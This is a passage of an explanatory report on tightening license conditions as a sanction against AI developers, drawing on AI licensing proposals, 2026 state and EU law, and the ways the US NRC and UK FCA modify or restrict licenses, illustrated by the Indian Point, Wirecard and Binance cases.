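# Tightening License Conditions as a Response to Noncompliance by AI Developers

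## What it means to tighten a license, and whether AI developers have one

A license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Banks, airlines, drug makers and nuclear reactor operators all need one. A license usually comes with conditions, which are terms the holder must meet to continue the licensed activity. A regulator can often change those conditions while the license is in force. It tightens the license when it responds to a holder's breaking the rules by setting conditions that demand more or allow less.

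Suppose a bar is licensed to serve alcohol until 2 a.m., and inspectors catch its staff serving sixteen-year-olds. The licensing board could send a warning letter or fine the owner, and the bar would open the next night on the same terms. It could suspend the license for a month or revoke it, and the bar would shut. Or it could let the bar stay open under new terms aimed at what went wrong, requiring an ID scanner at the door and last orders at 11 p.m. If the scanner is missing at the next inspection, the board can act on that new breach, which is easy to prove.

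On the usual ladder of sanctions, tightening a license comes above a warning or a fine and below suspension or revocation. A fine penalizes a past breach but doesn't restrict the activity. Suspension and revocation stop the activity, and regulators hesitate to use them where other people depend on it, as a town depends on its power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightens the licenses of reactor operators, and the UK Financial Conduct Authority restricts financial firms that it has authorized. Both can do this only because the company holds a continuing permission that it wants to keep. AI developers may have no such permission, and whether they do needs to be settled before discussing how to tighten it.

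Proposals to license AI mostly concern frontier models. A standard definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (a model that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because a regulator has to decide which companies to cover before anyone has tested the finished model.

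That is why laws use training compute instead, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The usual legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in US state laws. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at that speed would need about twelve days to reach 10^25 and nearly four months to reach 10^26. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the state's frontier AI law, also includes in the total any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to the model.

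A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer will test its models for dangerous abilities, which results would trigger extra safeguards, and how it will protect the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the companies first published voluntarily in 2023.

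### What a license could cover

"Licensing AI" can mean several things. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, splits the work into stages that a government could license separately: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would apply for a license to train a model in one of them and another to offer the finished model to customers. Anderljung and colleagues add in a footnote that a development or deployment license could cover either an activity, such as a single training run, or an entity, such as the company doing the training.

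How much a regulator can achieve by tightening a license mid-term depends almost entirely on what the license covers. Suppose the regulator licenses single deployments, and a company releases a model after the regulator examines and approves it. Six months later, the regulator learns that the company's security is so poor that an outsider could copy the weights of its next model, which is still in training. The license covers only the old model, so new terms wouldn't protect the one in training, and the regulator has to wait for the next application. If the company had published the old model's weights for anyone to download, new terms would have little effect even on that model. A license for a single training run would let the regulator tighten terms during the run, but runs last only months, and the license expires at the end of the run.

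A continuing license on the company, or on its development work as a whole, has no such gap because it is in force when the breach comes to light, it covers the model in training, and the company will still need it next year. Smith describes one version, a single license that a developer must get before development begins and can keep only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment.

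Anderljung and colleagues give several separate reasons for regulating development as well as deployment. Thieves or insiders can take a model before its release. Companies use models internally and test them on small groups long before a public launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be released to the general public. The white paper also cites precedents for regulating work that looks like mere research. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

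The objections are serious too, and the same authors raise them. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI work, and they thought that imposing it on the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Regulation can strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, and an agency that lacks expertise may end up relying on what the industry tells it. Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for tightening a license than for revoking one, because a regulator can revoke a license with a fairly crude understanding of what went wrong but needs a good one to write a condition that fixes the fault.

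### Licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

The main proposals describe in some detail how a developer would get permission and how it might lose that permission, but they include much less about what could happen in between.

In the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues sketch, a developer would get and keep a deployment license by showing that it complies with a set of safety standards. The regulator could also publicize breaches, fine developers and, in egregious cases, revoke the license. The scheme has no step for rewriting one developer's terms. Making the standards stricter would be rulemaking for the whole industry and would not single out the company that broke the rules.

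In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that comes closer to a company license. Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. Their licenses would depend on "maintaining" programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. A regulator would need continuing duties like these to tighten a license, but the framework does not specify whether the oversight body could change the duties of a company that neglected them.

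*Certified Safe* (2024) comes closest to describing a mid-license change. It outlines a system that borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a company planned to train on more than 10^26 FLOP. Before training, the company would apply for a Training Authorization. The application would set out the model's design, a timetable of compute use, safety measures and data center security. It would also include forecasts of the model's scores at successive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), with a tolerance range around each score.

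During the run, the company would test the model at those checkpoints. If a result fell outside its range, the company would have to revise its forecast for the rest of the run. If the revised forecast predicted abilities well beyond those in the original, the company would have to strengthen safety and security to match. In an extreme case, the agency's board could halt training. The schematic's example is a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through its run and seems likely to improve much more.

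This would tighten a permission already granted, and the company would know the trigger in advance. But the trigger is a surprise in the model's abilities, so the company may have done nothing wrong. For breaches after release, *Certified Safe* proposes familiar penalties. After an inspection, the agency could fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate. The agency could also write "special conditions" for a model with unusual features, as aviation regulators did for the Airbus A380, which has 32, but it would write them before issuing the certificate. Certificates also would not need regular renewal, which is when a regulator can most easily ask for more.

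*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licenses. Developers would need a training license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Data centers that can run more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute license, and anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license. The data-center threshold is low. A hundred H100 chips reach it, and the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a thousand times higher. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The brief gives neither the board nor the regulator an express power to amend an existing license.

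In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another bill, this one centered on evaluating models rather than licensing companies. Developers would have to put models above 10^26 FLOP through a federal evaluation program, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of $1 million for each day the model was in operation.

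An express power to amend a license is useful even to a regulator that can already revoke it. The regulator could probably get new terms by threatening to revoke the license unless the company agrees, but the company's lawyers will know that it is unlikely to shut down a leading AI company over a middling breach. A power to amend gives the regulator a smaller threat that it might actually carry out. It also makes the new terms binding, which private bargaining can't do without some further legal instrument.

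### Where the law stands in December 2026

The main AI safety laws, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, impose duties on companies that build frontier models but do not require them to get a license first.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with its own law on July 6. The three laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), except that Illinois adds independent audits.

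Two of them contain a clause that at first looks like a license. The New York State Senate's text bars large frontier developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois disclosure duty begins on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

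The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the company renews it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Neither text lets the state refuse a statement, attach terms to it, suspend it or revoke it, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. A developer meets it in full by filing accurate information and paying its share of the running costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a thousandth of the figure in the senators' 2025 bill.

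The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In New York, a developer that departs from its framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The framework therefore works a little like a set of license conditions, except that the developer writes them. A developer can loosen the terms if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days, but the state has no power to make one developer's framework stricter after a breach. New York's new AI office can issue rules that add reporting duties, but those rules apply across the industry.

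Under the EU AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these duties, but the company does not need a license from it to begin training.

The US has no federal licensing statute either. It came closest to licensing in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Some bills would create a formal one. A bill to ban superintelligence, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would in effect require federal permits for "advanced" AI work, according to Wilkins (2026), *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require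 Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a "full-on licensing regime" and contrasts it with the less prescriptive FRONTIER Act. Congress has passed none of the three.

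## How the US nuclear regulator changes a reactor's license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear power plants and keeps inspectors at them. A reactor's first license lasts up to forty years, and the NRC often wants to change the terms before it expires. To change them for one company, the NRC can issue an order modifying its license. The procedure is in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 2.202 (10 CFR 2.202). eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* has the text as of July 2026. The same section covers orders that suspend or revoke a license, so a company has roughly the same procedural rights whether the NRC wants it to retrain its guards or shut down its reactor.

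### What an order contains

When an order must take effect immediately, NRC staff can draft it from the NRC's five-part template, *Form 20-I*. They might use it, for example, if the NRC learned that technicians at a plant had been signing off on tests of a backup diesel generator without running them.

Part I identifies the company, the plant and the license, and states that the license authorizes operation only under the conditions written in it.

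Part II contains the facts. The drafter would give the date the NRC heard about the generator tests and list what its inspectors have established since. The investigation can still be going on, as it is in the template's sample wording. The NRC also doesn't need a violation, because section 2.202 lets it act on "potentially hazardous conditions" or on other facts it considers sufficient. If the technicians had run every test and the generator still kept failing, the NRC could order a fix.

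Part III explains why the facts justify the remedy. The official who signs the order states that they lack "reasonable assurance" that the company can run the plant within the rules and that the public will be safe. This is much easier to find than that an accident is likely. False test records could be enough, because the NRC relies on such records to know whether the generator works. To make the new terms take effect immediately, the official must also find that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful.

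Part IV cites the NRC's legal powers and lists the new terms. Here they might require the company to repeat all the missing tests within ten days and have a second engineer witness every test for a year. Part IV also lets the NRC's regional administrator relax or cancel any of the terms if the company shows good cause.

Part V describes how the company can respond. It has 20 days to answer in writing and under oath, unless the order sets another period. It must admit or deny each allegation and give any reasons why the NRC should not have issued the order. In the same 20 days, the company or anyone else the order adversely affects can demand a hearing. If nobody does, the terms become final without further action.

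A hearing can decide only whether the order should stand, so neighbors who think its terms are too weak can't use the hearing to get stronger ones, as a federal appeals court held in *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983). If an order takes effect immediately, the company must obey it while waiting for the hearing, although it can ask the presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect for lack of evidence.

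The company can also consent to the order. Under section 2.202, this means giving up its right to a hearing and to challenge the agreed terms before the commission or in court. The order has the same force as one the NRC issues after a full hearing. Most of the NRC's recent orders to companies were issued with this kind of consent.

### Why the original terms are not fixed

The template cites seven provisions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Sections 103 and 104b let the NRC license reactors, with 104b covering many of the older ones. Sections 161b and 161i let it issue orders to protect health and reduce danger to life and property, and section 161o lets it require records, reports and inspections. Under section 182, the NRC can require further written statements from a company at any time during the license to help decide whether to modify or revoke it. Section 186 lists the grounds for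 revocation, which include false statements in the application and failure to run the plant as the license requires.

Section 187, which the template doesn't cite, makes the terms of every license subject to change through amendments to the Act or through the NRC's rules. It is the most direct answer to a company that wants to keep its original terms. A reactor operator accepts from the start that the government may rewrite its license, whereas a party to an ordinary contract can't change the price or the delivery date just because it has learned something new.

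The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, gives the operator some protection against expensive new requirements. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that the NRC requires because it has adopted a new rule or a new reading of an old one. Before requiring a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety or security and that the increase justifies the cost. Section 2.202 applies the backfit rule to orders that modify a reactor license, unless the operator has consented.

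Suppose the NRC approved a three-meter flood wall at a plant in 1980 and now thinks it should be four meters high. The company hasn't broken any rules. The NRC would have to estimate how much risk the extra meter removes and weigh that against the cost of building it, including any electricity sales the plant loses during construction.

The cost test does not apply when the NRC finds that a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. Adequate protection is the minimum level of safety the Act requires, and a plant below that minimum may not operate. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost in deciding what adequate protection requires, and the NRC rewrote the rule to match. The NRC relied on this exception in March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan. It ordered US reactor operators, who had not broken any rule, to prepare ways of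 cooling their fuel after a natural disaster worse than their plants were designed for.

Another exception, which matters more after a breach, lets the NRC skip the cost test if a change is necessary to bring a plant back into compliance with its license, the rules or an earlier order, or to make the company keep its written commitments. So the company with the false test records could not object that rerunning the tests costs too much.

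However, the exception covers only steps that restore compliance. If the NRC also wanted the company to retrain every manager and give talks to the rest of the industry about its mistakes, it would have a harder time showing that the exception covers those steps. Without the exception, it would need a cost analysis, a finding about adequate protection, or the company's consent. Consent is usually the quickest, which gives the NRC a good reason to negotiate.

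### From a letter to an imposed order

The NRC has three main ways to put new demands on a single plant. They differ in who sets the terms and how binding those terms are.

| Instrument | Who writes the terms | Does it bind? | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory action letter | The company makes commitments and the NRC records them in a letter | The commitments are not license conditions | The NRC can turn them into an order |
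| Confirmatory order | The NRC drafts the order from terms the company has accepted, often in mediation | Yes, and the company gives up its right to a hearing | Civil penalties or a further order, and criminal prosecution if the breach is willful |
| Imposed order | The NRC alone | Yes, though the company can demand a hearing | The same as for a confirmatory order |

The NRC can issue a confirmatory action letter quickly because it does not have to make formal findings or offer a hearing. The letter still has considerable force when a reactor is already shut down and the company wants to restart it.

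In January 2012, a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator at the San Onofre plant in California, and engineers then found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The operator, Southern California Edison, committed to keeping both reactors shut until it had found the causes of the wear, acted to prevent more, reported the results in writing and received the NRC's agreement to a restart. The NRC recorded these commitments in a letter of March 27, 2012. That October, Edison proposed running one of the reactors at 70 percent power for five months.

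Opponents argued that the NRC was effectively amending the license by letter, avoiding the public hearing that an amendment would require. A panel of the NRC's administrative judges agreed in May 2013. Edison announced the next month that it would close the plant permanently, and the commission later vacated the ruling because the closure had left nothing to decide. Letters are fast partly because outsiders are excluded from the process, and the San Onofre case shows that this exclusion can become a legal weakness when a letter effectively amends the license.

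A confirmatory order makes the company's promises legally binding. The NRC's *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Operations* (2014) concerns a Christmas Eve shift at the Palisades plant in Michigan. A security supervisor had asked for leave, and a manager assigned two hours of the shift to someone who had not finished the required training. The stand-in told the manager so several times. NRC investigators concluded that the manager and the stand-in had both willfully broken the rules.

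The company, Entergy, asked for mediation, and the two sides met with a professional mediator for a day in May 2014. Entergy agreed to check the qualifications for every security post at all its nuclear plants and to train staff on the changes. It also agreed to hold quarterly meetings with each security team at Palisades until mid-2016, present the incident at industry meetings, and arrange an independent review of whether the measures had worked. (NRC orders at the Millstone and Davis-Besse plants also involved outside reviewers.) In return, the NRC agreed not to propose a fine or issue a notice of violation, its standard formal citation. Entergy never accepted that the breach was willful, and the two sides recorded their disagreement.

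This agreement gave the NRC much more than a fix for the two-hour staffing lapse. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024* lists this as a general advantage of mediation, which typically gets the agency broader corrective action than ordinary enforcement aimed at restoring compliance. The company also gains, because it keeps a violation off its record and helps write terms it can accept. The public learns less, however, because nobody formally rules on whether the company broke the law or how serious the violation was.

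The NRC can issue a confirmatory order even when there has been no breach. Another NRC template, *Confirmatory Order Modifying License*, covers plants that apply for permission to arm their guards with weapons that state law would forbid. The order in the Indian Point case resulted from a new act of Congress.

### The Indian Point sirens

The Indian Point plant stood on the Hudson River about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan. Its emergency sirens ran on grid power, so a storm or attack that damaged the reactors could also have cut power to the sirens. In August 2005, Congress told the NRC to require backup power for the warning system of any nuclear plant with more than 15 million people within 50 miles. According to the NRC, only Indian Point met that threshold.

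Entergy, which also ran Indian Point, accepted the new terms and waived its right to a hearing on January 31, 2006, and the NRC issued the order the same day. Compliance with the *Confirmatory Order Modifying License to Require Backup Power* (2006) is unusually easy to check. Backup batteries had to keep each siren on standby for 24 hours without mains power and then sound it for 15 minutes, even in the worst weather the siren was built for and with the batteries near the end of their life. Entergy had to submit a schedule within 60 days, send a progress report by June 30, and have the system working by January 30, 2007.

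The order also specified how Entergy would prove the sirens were reliable. After the system went into service, Entergy would report on regular tests until it had passed three in a row, 25 to 45 days apart. To pass, a test needed a success rate of 97 percent across the whole emergency zone and a failure rate of no more than 10 percent in any one county. A siren counted as having failed if the monitoring system reported that it had not sounded, even if it had.

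Entergy decided to build an entirely new system and fell behind schedule. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, from May 2009, gives the full chronology. On January 11, 2007, Entergy asked for more time because it had found that a radio tower needed structural repairs before it could carry the new antennas. NRC staff considered when Entergy had discovered the problem and how much control it had over the repairs. They moved the deadline to April 15 after concluding that Entergy could not reasonably have foreseen the problem earlier and had acted in good faith.

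On April 13, two days before the new deadline, Entergy asked for another extension, to August 31, this time because the sirens were not responding reliably to radio signals. The NRC refused the same day because Entergy had known, or should have known, about the difficulties when it asked for the first extension. On April 23 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $130,000. Entergy admitted the violation, promised to have the system running by August 24, and paid on May 23, as the NRC (2007) confirmed.

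Entergy had missed two deadlines and was now promising to meet a third, August 24. On July 30 the NRC issued a new order, effective immediately, that made that date binding. The order also tightened the terms. Entergy had a week to submit a schedule of every remaining step and identify the uncertain ones. It had to finish training the staff of four counties and keep the old sirens working as a backup. Before switching to the new system, it also had to get approval from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which sets standards for public warning systems.

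The need for FEMA's approval made the deadline impossible to meet. At a meeting on August 20, FEMA officials said their review would take at least 45 days because Entergy planned to send them information as late as August 22. That would have put the earliest approval in October. Entergy asked the NRC on August 23 to adjust the order. The NRC refused and on August 30 issued another notice of violation, this time without a fine. In September, FEMA concluded that the new system was not adequate.

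In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2008), sent on January 24, the NRC held Entergy responsible even though another agency's timetable had played a part. The NRC reasoned that Entergy had proposed the August date itself, had included spare time for dealing with outside organizations, and had been slow to give FEMA what it needed. The usual starting penalty for a violation of this severity was $65,000, but the NRC proposed $650,000 to stress that companies must comply promptly with its orders. Entergy agreed to pay the following month, according to News 12's *Indian Point pays price for missing new siren deadline* (2008).

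The NRC handled the last part of the case with its mildest instrument, a confirmatory action letter. For some households at the edges of the zone, the sirens would be quieter than FEMA's guidance required, so Entergy offered them radios that sound an alarm. The NRC (2008) announced that about 2,000 households would get one. Its letter of August 22, 2008 recorded the offer, including details such as fresh batteries every year and a register of addresses. FEMA gave provisional approval the same day, and the new sirens went into service on August 27, almost 19 months after the original deadline. They passed the three required tests that autumn. The NRC inspected the work, found that Entergy had met all the terms of both orders and the letter, and closed the case in March 2009.

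The penalties came to $780,000. Indian Point's two reactors could generate about 2,000 megawatts, so at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, their output would have sold for that much in under eight hours. A local group, Friends United for Sustainable Energy, had petitioned the NRC to suspend the licenses until the sirens had full approval, and to fine Entergy $130,000 for every day after September 28, 2007. That fine would have reached about $43 million by the time the sirens went into service.

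The NRC rejected the petition because the old sirens had worked throughout and the delay had not measurably affected public safety. This reasoning seems right for the shutdown, which would have taken two large reactors off the grid over a missing backup. It is less convincing for the fines, because Entergy had repeatedly missed binding deadlines and the penalties were probably too small to discourage another month of delay.

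The orders did get the sirens built, and they were easy to enforce. They set a deadline and listed the required tests, so when Entergy missed the deadline, the NRC didn't have to argue about whether the plant was safe overall. The relaxation clause also let the NRC treat an unexpected problem with a radio tower differently from one that Entergy should have foreseen.

### How often the NRC uses orders

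Orders are a small part of the NRC's enforcement. According to its annual report, the agency took 73 "escalated" actions in 2024, its term for the more serious ones. Of these, 54 were notices of violation without a penalty, 14 were notices with proposed penalties totaling $188,000, and five were orders. One order imposed a penalty, and another banned an individual from licensed work. The other three were confirmatory orders, all from mediation. The report lists no order that changed a license against the holder's wishes, and nobody had a hearing over an enforcement action that year.

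None of the three confirmatory orders went to a reactor operator. The NRC's *2024 Confirmatory Orders* (2024) lists the recipients as Glow Rhino, Mistras Group and Curium. Curium's case involved a medical isotope shipping cask that left a shielded room with a highly contaminated part inside and spread contamination across the site. Mistras's case involved false calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants.

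The total hardly changed in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary of that year's report, counts 71 escalated actions, including 56 notices without penalties and 12 with them, so at most three were orders. The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* has seven entries, six of them notices of violation. The seventh is a confirmatory order for the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where a valve on the reactor vessel had been in the wrong position. The NRC and the plant's operator mediated for two days in June and had an order by July 16. The operator agreed to wide-ranging corrections, and the NRC dropped six apparent violations without a citation or a fine.

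The number of nuclear power plants under new confirmatory orders varies from year to year. The NRC's *2019 Confirmatory Orders* includes three plants, Farley, Vogtle and Wolf Creek. Its *2022 Confirmatory Orders* has nine entries, none of them for a working power plant.

Companies in mediation know that the NRC could impose terms if the talks fail, which probably helps explain why so many consent. Mediation also spares them a citation and a fine, and some might accept the same terms for that reason alone. The enforcement figures can't separate the two motives because they don't show what companies would have accepted if the NRC couldn't impose an order.

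The NRC's powers to issue orders have changed little during a busy period of reform. The NRC (2026) put a revised Enforcement Policy into effect on February 27. The revision reorganizes the guidance on lost radioactive sources, adds a section on spent-fuel storage and updates the examples of violation severity. None of the changes the agency lists concerns orders modifying licenses. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the commissioners also allowed more flexibility in adjusting some base penalties. The maximum penalty stays at $372,240 per violation per day in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026).

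Larger changes may follow from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In March 2026, the NRC published one of the resulting proposals, which would streamline contested hearings in licensing cases. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, gave October 20 as the target date for the final rule.

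## How the UK financial regulator restricts a firm it has authorized

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises tens of thousands of UK firms, from one-person mortgage brokers to global banks, and it restricts them far more often than the NRC modifies a reactor license. A firm needs authorization to carry on regulated activities, such as advising on investments, and its permission lists which ones it may carry on. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, gives banks and insurers their permission, and the FCA must consult it before restricting them.

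### Two ways to tighten a permission

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the FCA two main powers. Under section 55J, it can vary a firm's permission by removing an activity, changing an activity's description or adding a limitation. Under section 55L, it can leave the permitted activities unchanged and impose a requirement, which is a duty to do something or not to do it. If the firm didn't ask for the requirement, the FCA calls it an own-initiative requirement.

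Suppose a small firm has permission to advise on both shares and pensions, and its pension advice is bad. The FCA could vary the permission by removing pension advice or limiting it to professional clients. Or it could leave the permission intact and require the firm to take no new pension clients until it has retrained its advisers.

A requirement can also cover matters that would not appear in a list of activities. The FCA's *SUP 6B Variation and cancellation of permission and imposition of requirements*, the guidance in force since June 2025, gives several examples. The FCA might forbid a firm from holding clients' money or selling any of its assets, in the UK or elsewhere. It might also make the firm transfer its assets to an approved trustee.

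The same grounds apply to both powers. The FCA can act if it appears that a firm is failing, or is "likely to fail", to meet the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for staying authorized. A firm must have adequate resources and a suitable business model, be fit and proper to do its work, and be capable of effective supervision. The FCA can also act if the firm has not used its permission for twelve months, or if acting would advance one of the FCA's operational objectives, such as protecting consumers. (A further ground applies only to certain fund managers.)

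The FCA doesn't have to prove a breach to restrict a firm. If a broker is still paying its bills but probably owes customers more compensation than it can afford, the FCA can freeze its assets before it misses a payment. The NRC's "reasonable assurance" test works in much the same way, because both regulators can act once they lose confidence in a company.

The FCA's guidance requires a restriction to be proportionate to its aim, but the FCA has no equivalent of the NRC's backfit rule, which requires a formal cost analysis. The FCA weighs the likely harm to consumers against the effect on the firm's business and customers, and considers how the firm has behaved. A firm that found the problem through its own checks and reported it promptly has a better case against a restriction than one that misled the regulator.

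The FCA can cancel a permission on these grounds too, but it then has to withdraw the firm's authorization. If a failing firm still holds customers' money, the FCA may want to keep the firm authorized so that it can supervise an orderly closure. It can instead remove every activity from the permission and keep the empty permission in force for as long as it needs to.

### The notices

Section 55Y, *Exercise of own-initiative power*, sets out the procedure. The FCA starts by sending the firm a first supervisory notice, which describes the restriction, gives the reasons for it and states when it takes effect. It also states how long the firm has to make representations (arguments against the restriction) and that the firm can take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to the FCA's decisions.

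The FCA can make the restriction take effect immediately or on a set date only if it reasonably considers that timing necessary. Otherwise the restriction takes effect when the matter is "no longer open to review", meaning that the time for going to the Tribunal has run out or that the Tribunal and any higher court have finished with the case. A firm could therefore delay an ordinary restriction for a long time by contesting it, and a delayed restriction would not protect customers whose money was disappearing.

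Under the guidance, immediate action is likely to be appropriate when customers may be losing money, criminals may be using the firm, the firm may have given the FCA misleading information, or a serious problem among its owners may cast doubt on whether it meets its threshold conditions.

If the firm makes representations and the FCA stands by its decision, the FCA sends a second supervisory notice, and the firm can again go to the Tribunal. To set different terms, the FCA must send a new notice that gives reasons and another chance to respond. It can also drop the restriction. If the firm makes no representations, the FCA sends no second notice, and a restriction already in effect continues, according to the FCA's *DEPP 2 Statutory notices and the allocation of decision making*.

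Section 55Y gives these rights only to the firm, whereas anyone adversely affected by an NRC order can demand a hearing. The public still usually learns about an imposed restriction. When the restriction takes effect, the FCA must publish whatever information it considers appropriate. It normally publishes the notice and updates the Financial Services Register, the public record of what each firm may do.

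### Who decides

An FCA case team gathers the evidence and recommends a restriction, and either a senior staff committee or an individual staff member decides whether to impose it. Before November 2021, many of these decisions went to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, which is separate from the case teams. In *Issuing statutory notices* (2021), the FCA moved them to its staff so that it could respond faster. The Regulatory Decisions Committee kept cases in which the FCA wants to punish a firm or ban a person from the industry.

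The law still requires some separation between the people who investigate and the people who decide. Under section 395, in *Part XXVI Notices*, someone who did not directly help establish the evidence must normally make the decision or take part in it. The FCA can set this rule aside for a supervisory notice if it considers this necessary for its objectives, but a director or someone more senior must then decide. A decision to remove a whole type of activity or freeze a firm's assets also needs someone at that level.

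*Changes to FCA decision making* (2021), a commentary by the law firm DWF, criticizes how many checks the new process removed. The decision-maker can take advice from the same lawyers as the case team, and the regulated firm doesn't see what the decision-maker and case team wrote to each other. The firm can argue its case in person only in exceptional circumstances. The FCA's procedures confirm these details.

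These shortcuts seem reasonable for a freeze that lasts a weekend but are harder to justify for a restriction that lasts two years, which gives the FCA plenty of time for a more independent review. The FCA has imposed restrictions of both lengths.

### Wirecard Card Solutions

Wirecard Card Solutions, a company in Newcastle, issued electronic money, mostly on prepaid cards. Several other financial technology companies ran their own cards and accounts on its systems. In June 2020, €1.9 billion turned out to be missing from the accounts of its German parent, Wirecard AG.

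The FCA began with a narrow restriction on June 19. According to the FCA's *Requirements Have Been Imposed On Wirecard's Authorisation* (2020), the UK company could not pay out or reduce the money it held for customers except on their instructions. The FCA acted under the Electronic Money Regulations 2011 rather than section 55L, because electronic money companies have a separate kind of authorization. The two powers are very similar, and the FCA calls a restriction imposed under either one an own-initiative requirement.

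The parent filed for insolvency on June 25. The next day, the FCA ordered the UK company to stop all regulated activities and not to dispose of any assets or funds. The company also had to tell its customers, on its website and directly, that it could no longer do regulated business.

This kept customers' money in place but also stopped them from spending it. One affected company, Pockit, had roughly 500,000 customers, according to IPS News' *FCA suspends Wirecard's UK subsidiary*. Some people received their welfare benefits in accounts they could no longer use, and the FCA spent the weekend working with other parts of government to arrange help for them.

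The FCA had a good reason to accept this harm for a few days. The UK's financial compensation scheme doesn't cover electronic money, so customers depended on the company keeping their funds separate from its own. If those funds had gone missing like the €1.9 billion, customers could have lost them permanently.

On Monday, June 29, the FCA gave written consent for the company to resume business, and the ban ended at one minute past midnight, after less than four days. The FCA's *Wirecard can resume regulated activity* (2020) explains that some restrictions stayed in place, including limits on where the company could hold customers' money and on transfers of its own assets.

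Within eleven days, the FCA imposed a narrow restriction, replaced it with a nearly total one and then loosened that. A cancellation would have been much harder to adjust so quickly. But the FCA did not supervise the German parent, so it could do nothing about the missing money or the insolvency. On August 28, the UK company announced that it would close its regulated business, as the FCA's *Wirecard has announced that it is winding-down its business* (2020) reports. The cards kept working while the company arranged to move customers to other providers.

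The case shows how a restriction on one company can hurt the customers of many others. Suddenly stopping an AI developer from operating would do the same if other companies had built their products on its models.

### Binance Markets Limited

Binance was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange in 2021. Its group bought a small authorized investment firm in May 2020 and renamed it Binance Markets Limited. The FCA worried that the firm was advertising itself as authorized to sell cryptocurrency, which it wasn't. The firm applied for a restriction that required it to stop such marketing. The restriction took effect on June 30, 2020, and the firm corrected its advertisements.

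In April and May 2021, the FCA sent the firm two formal demands for information about how the group was organized and which legal entity ran Binance.com. The firm refused to answer some of the questions, arguing that they weren't relevant to its own business. It also confirmed that it had done no regulated business since the takeover.

The FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2021), dated June 25, imposed five requirements under section 55L:

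- The firm could not carry on any regulated activity without the FCA's written consent, with immediate effect.
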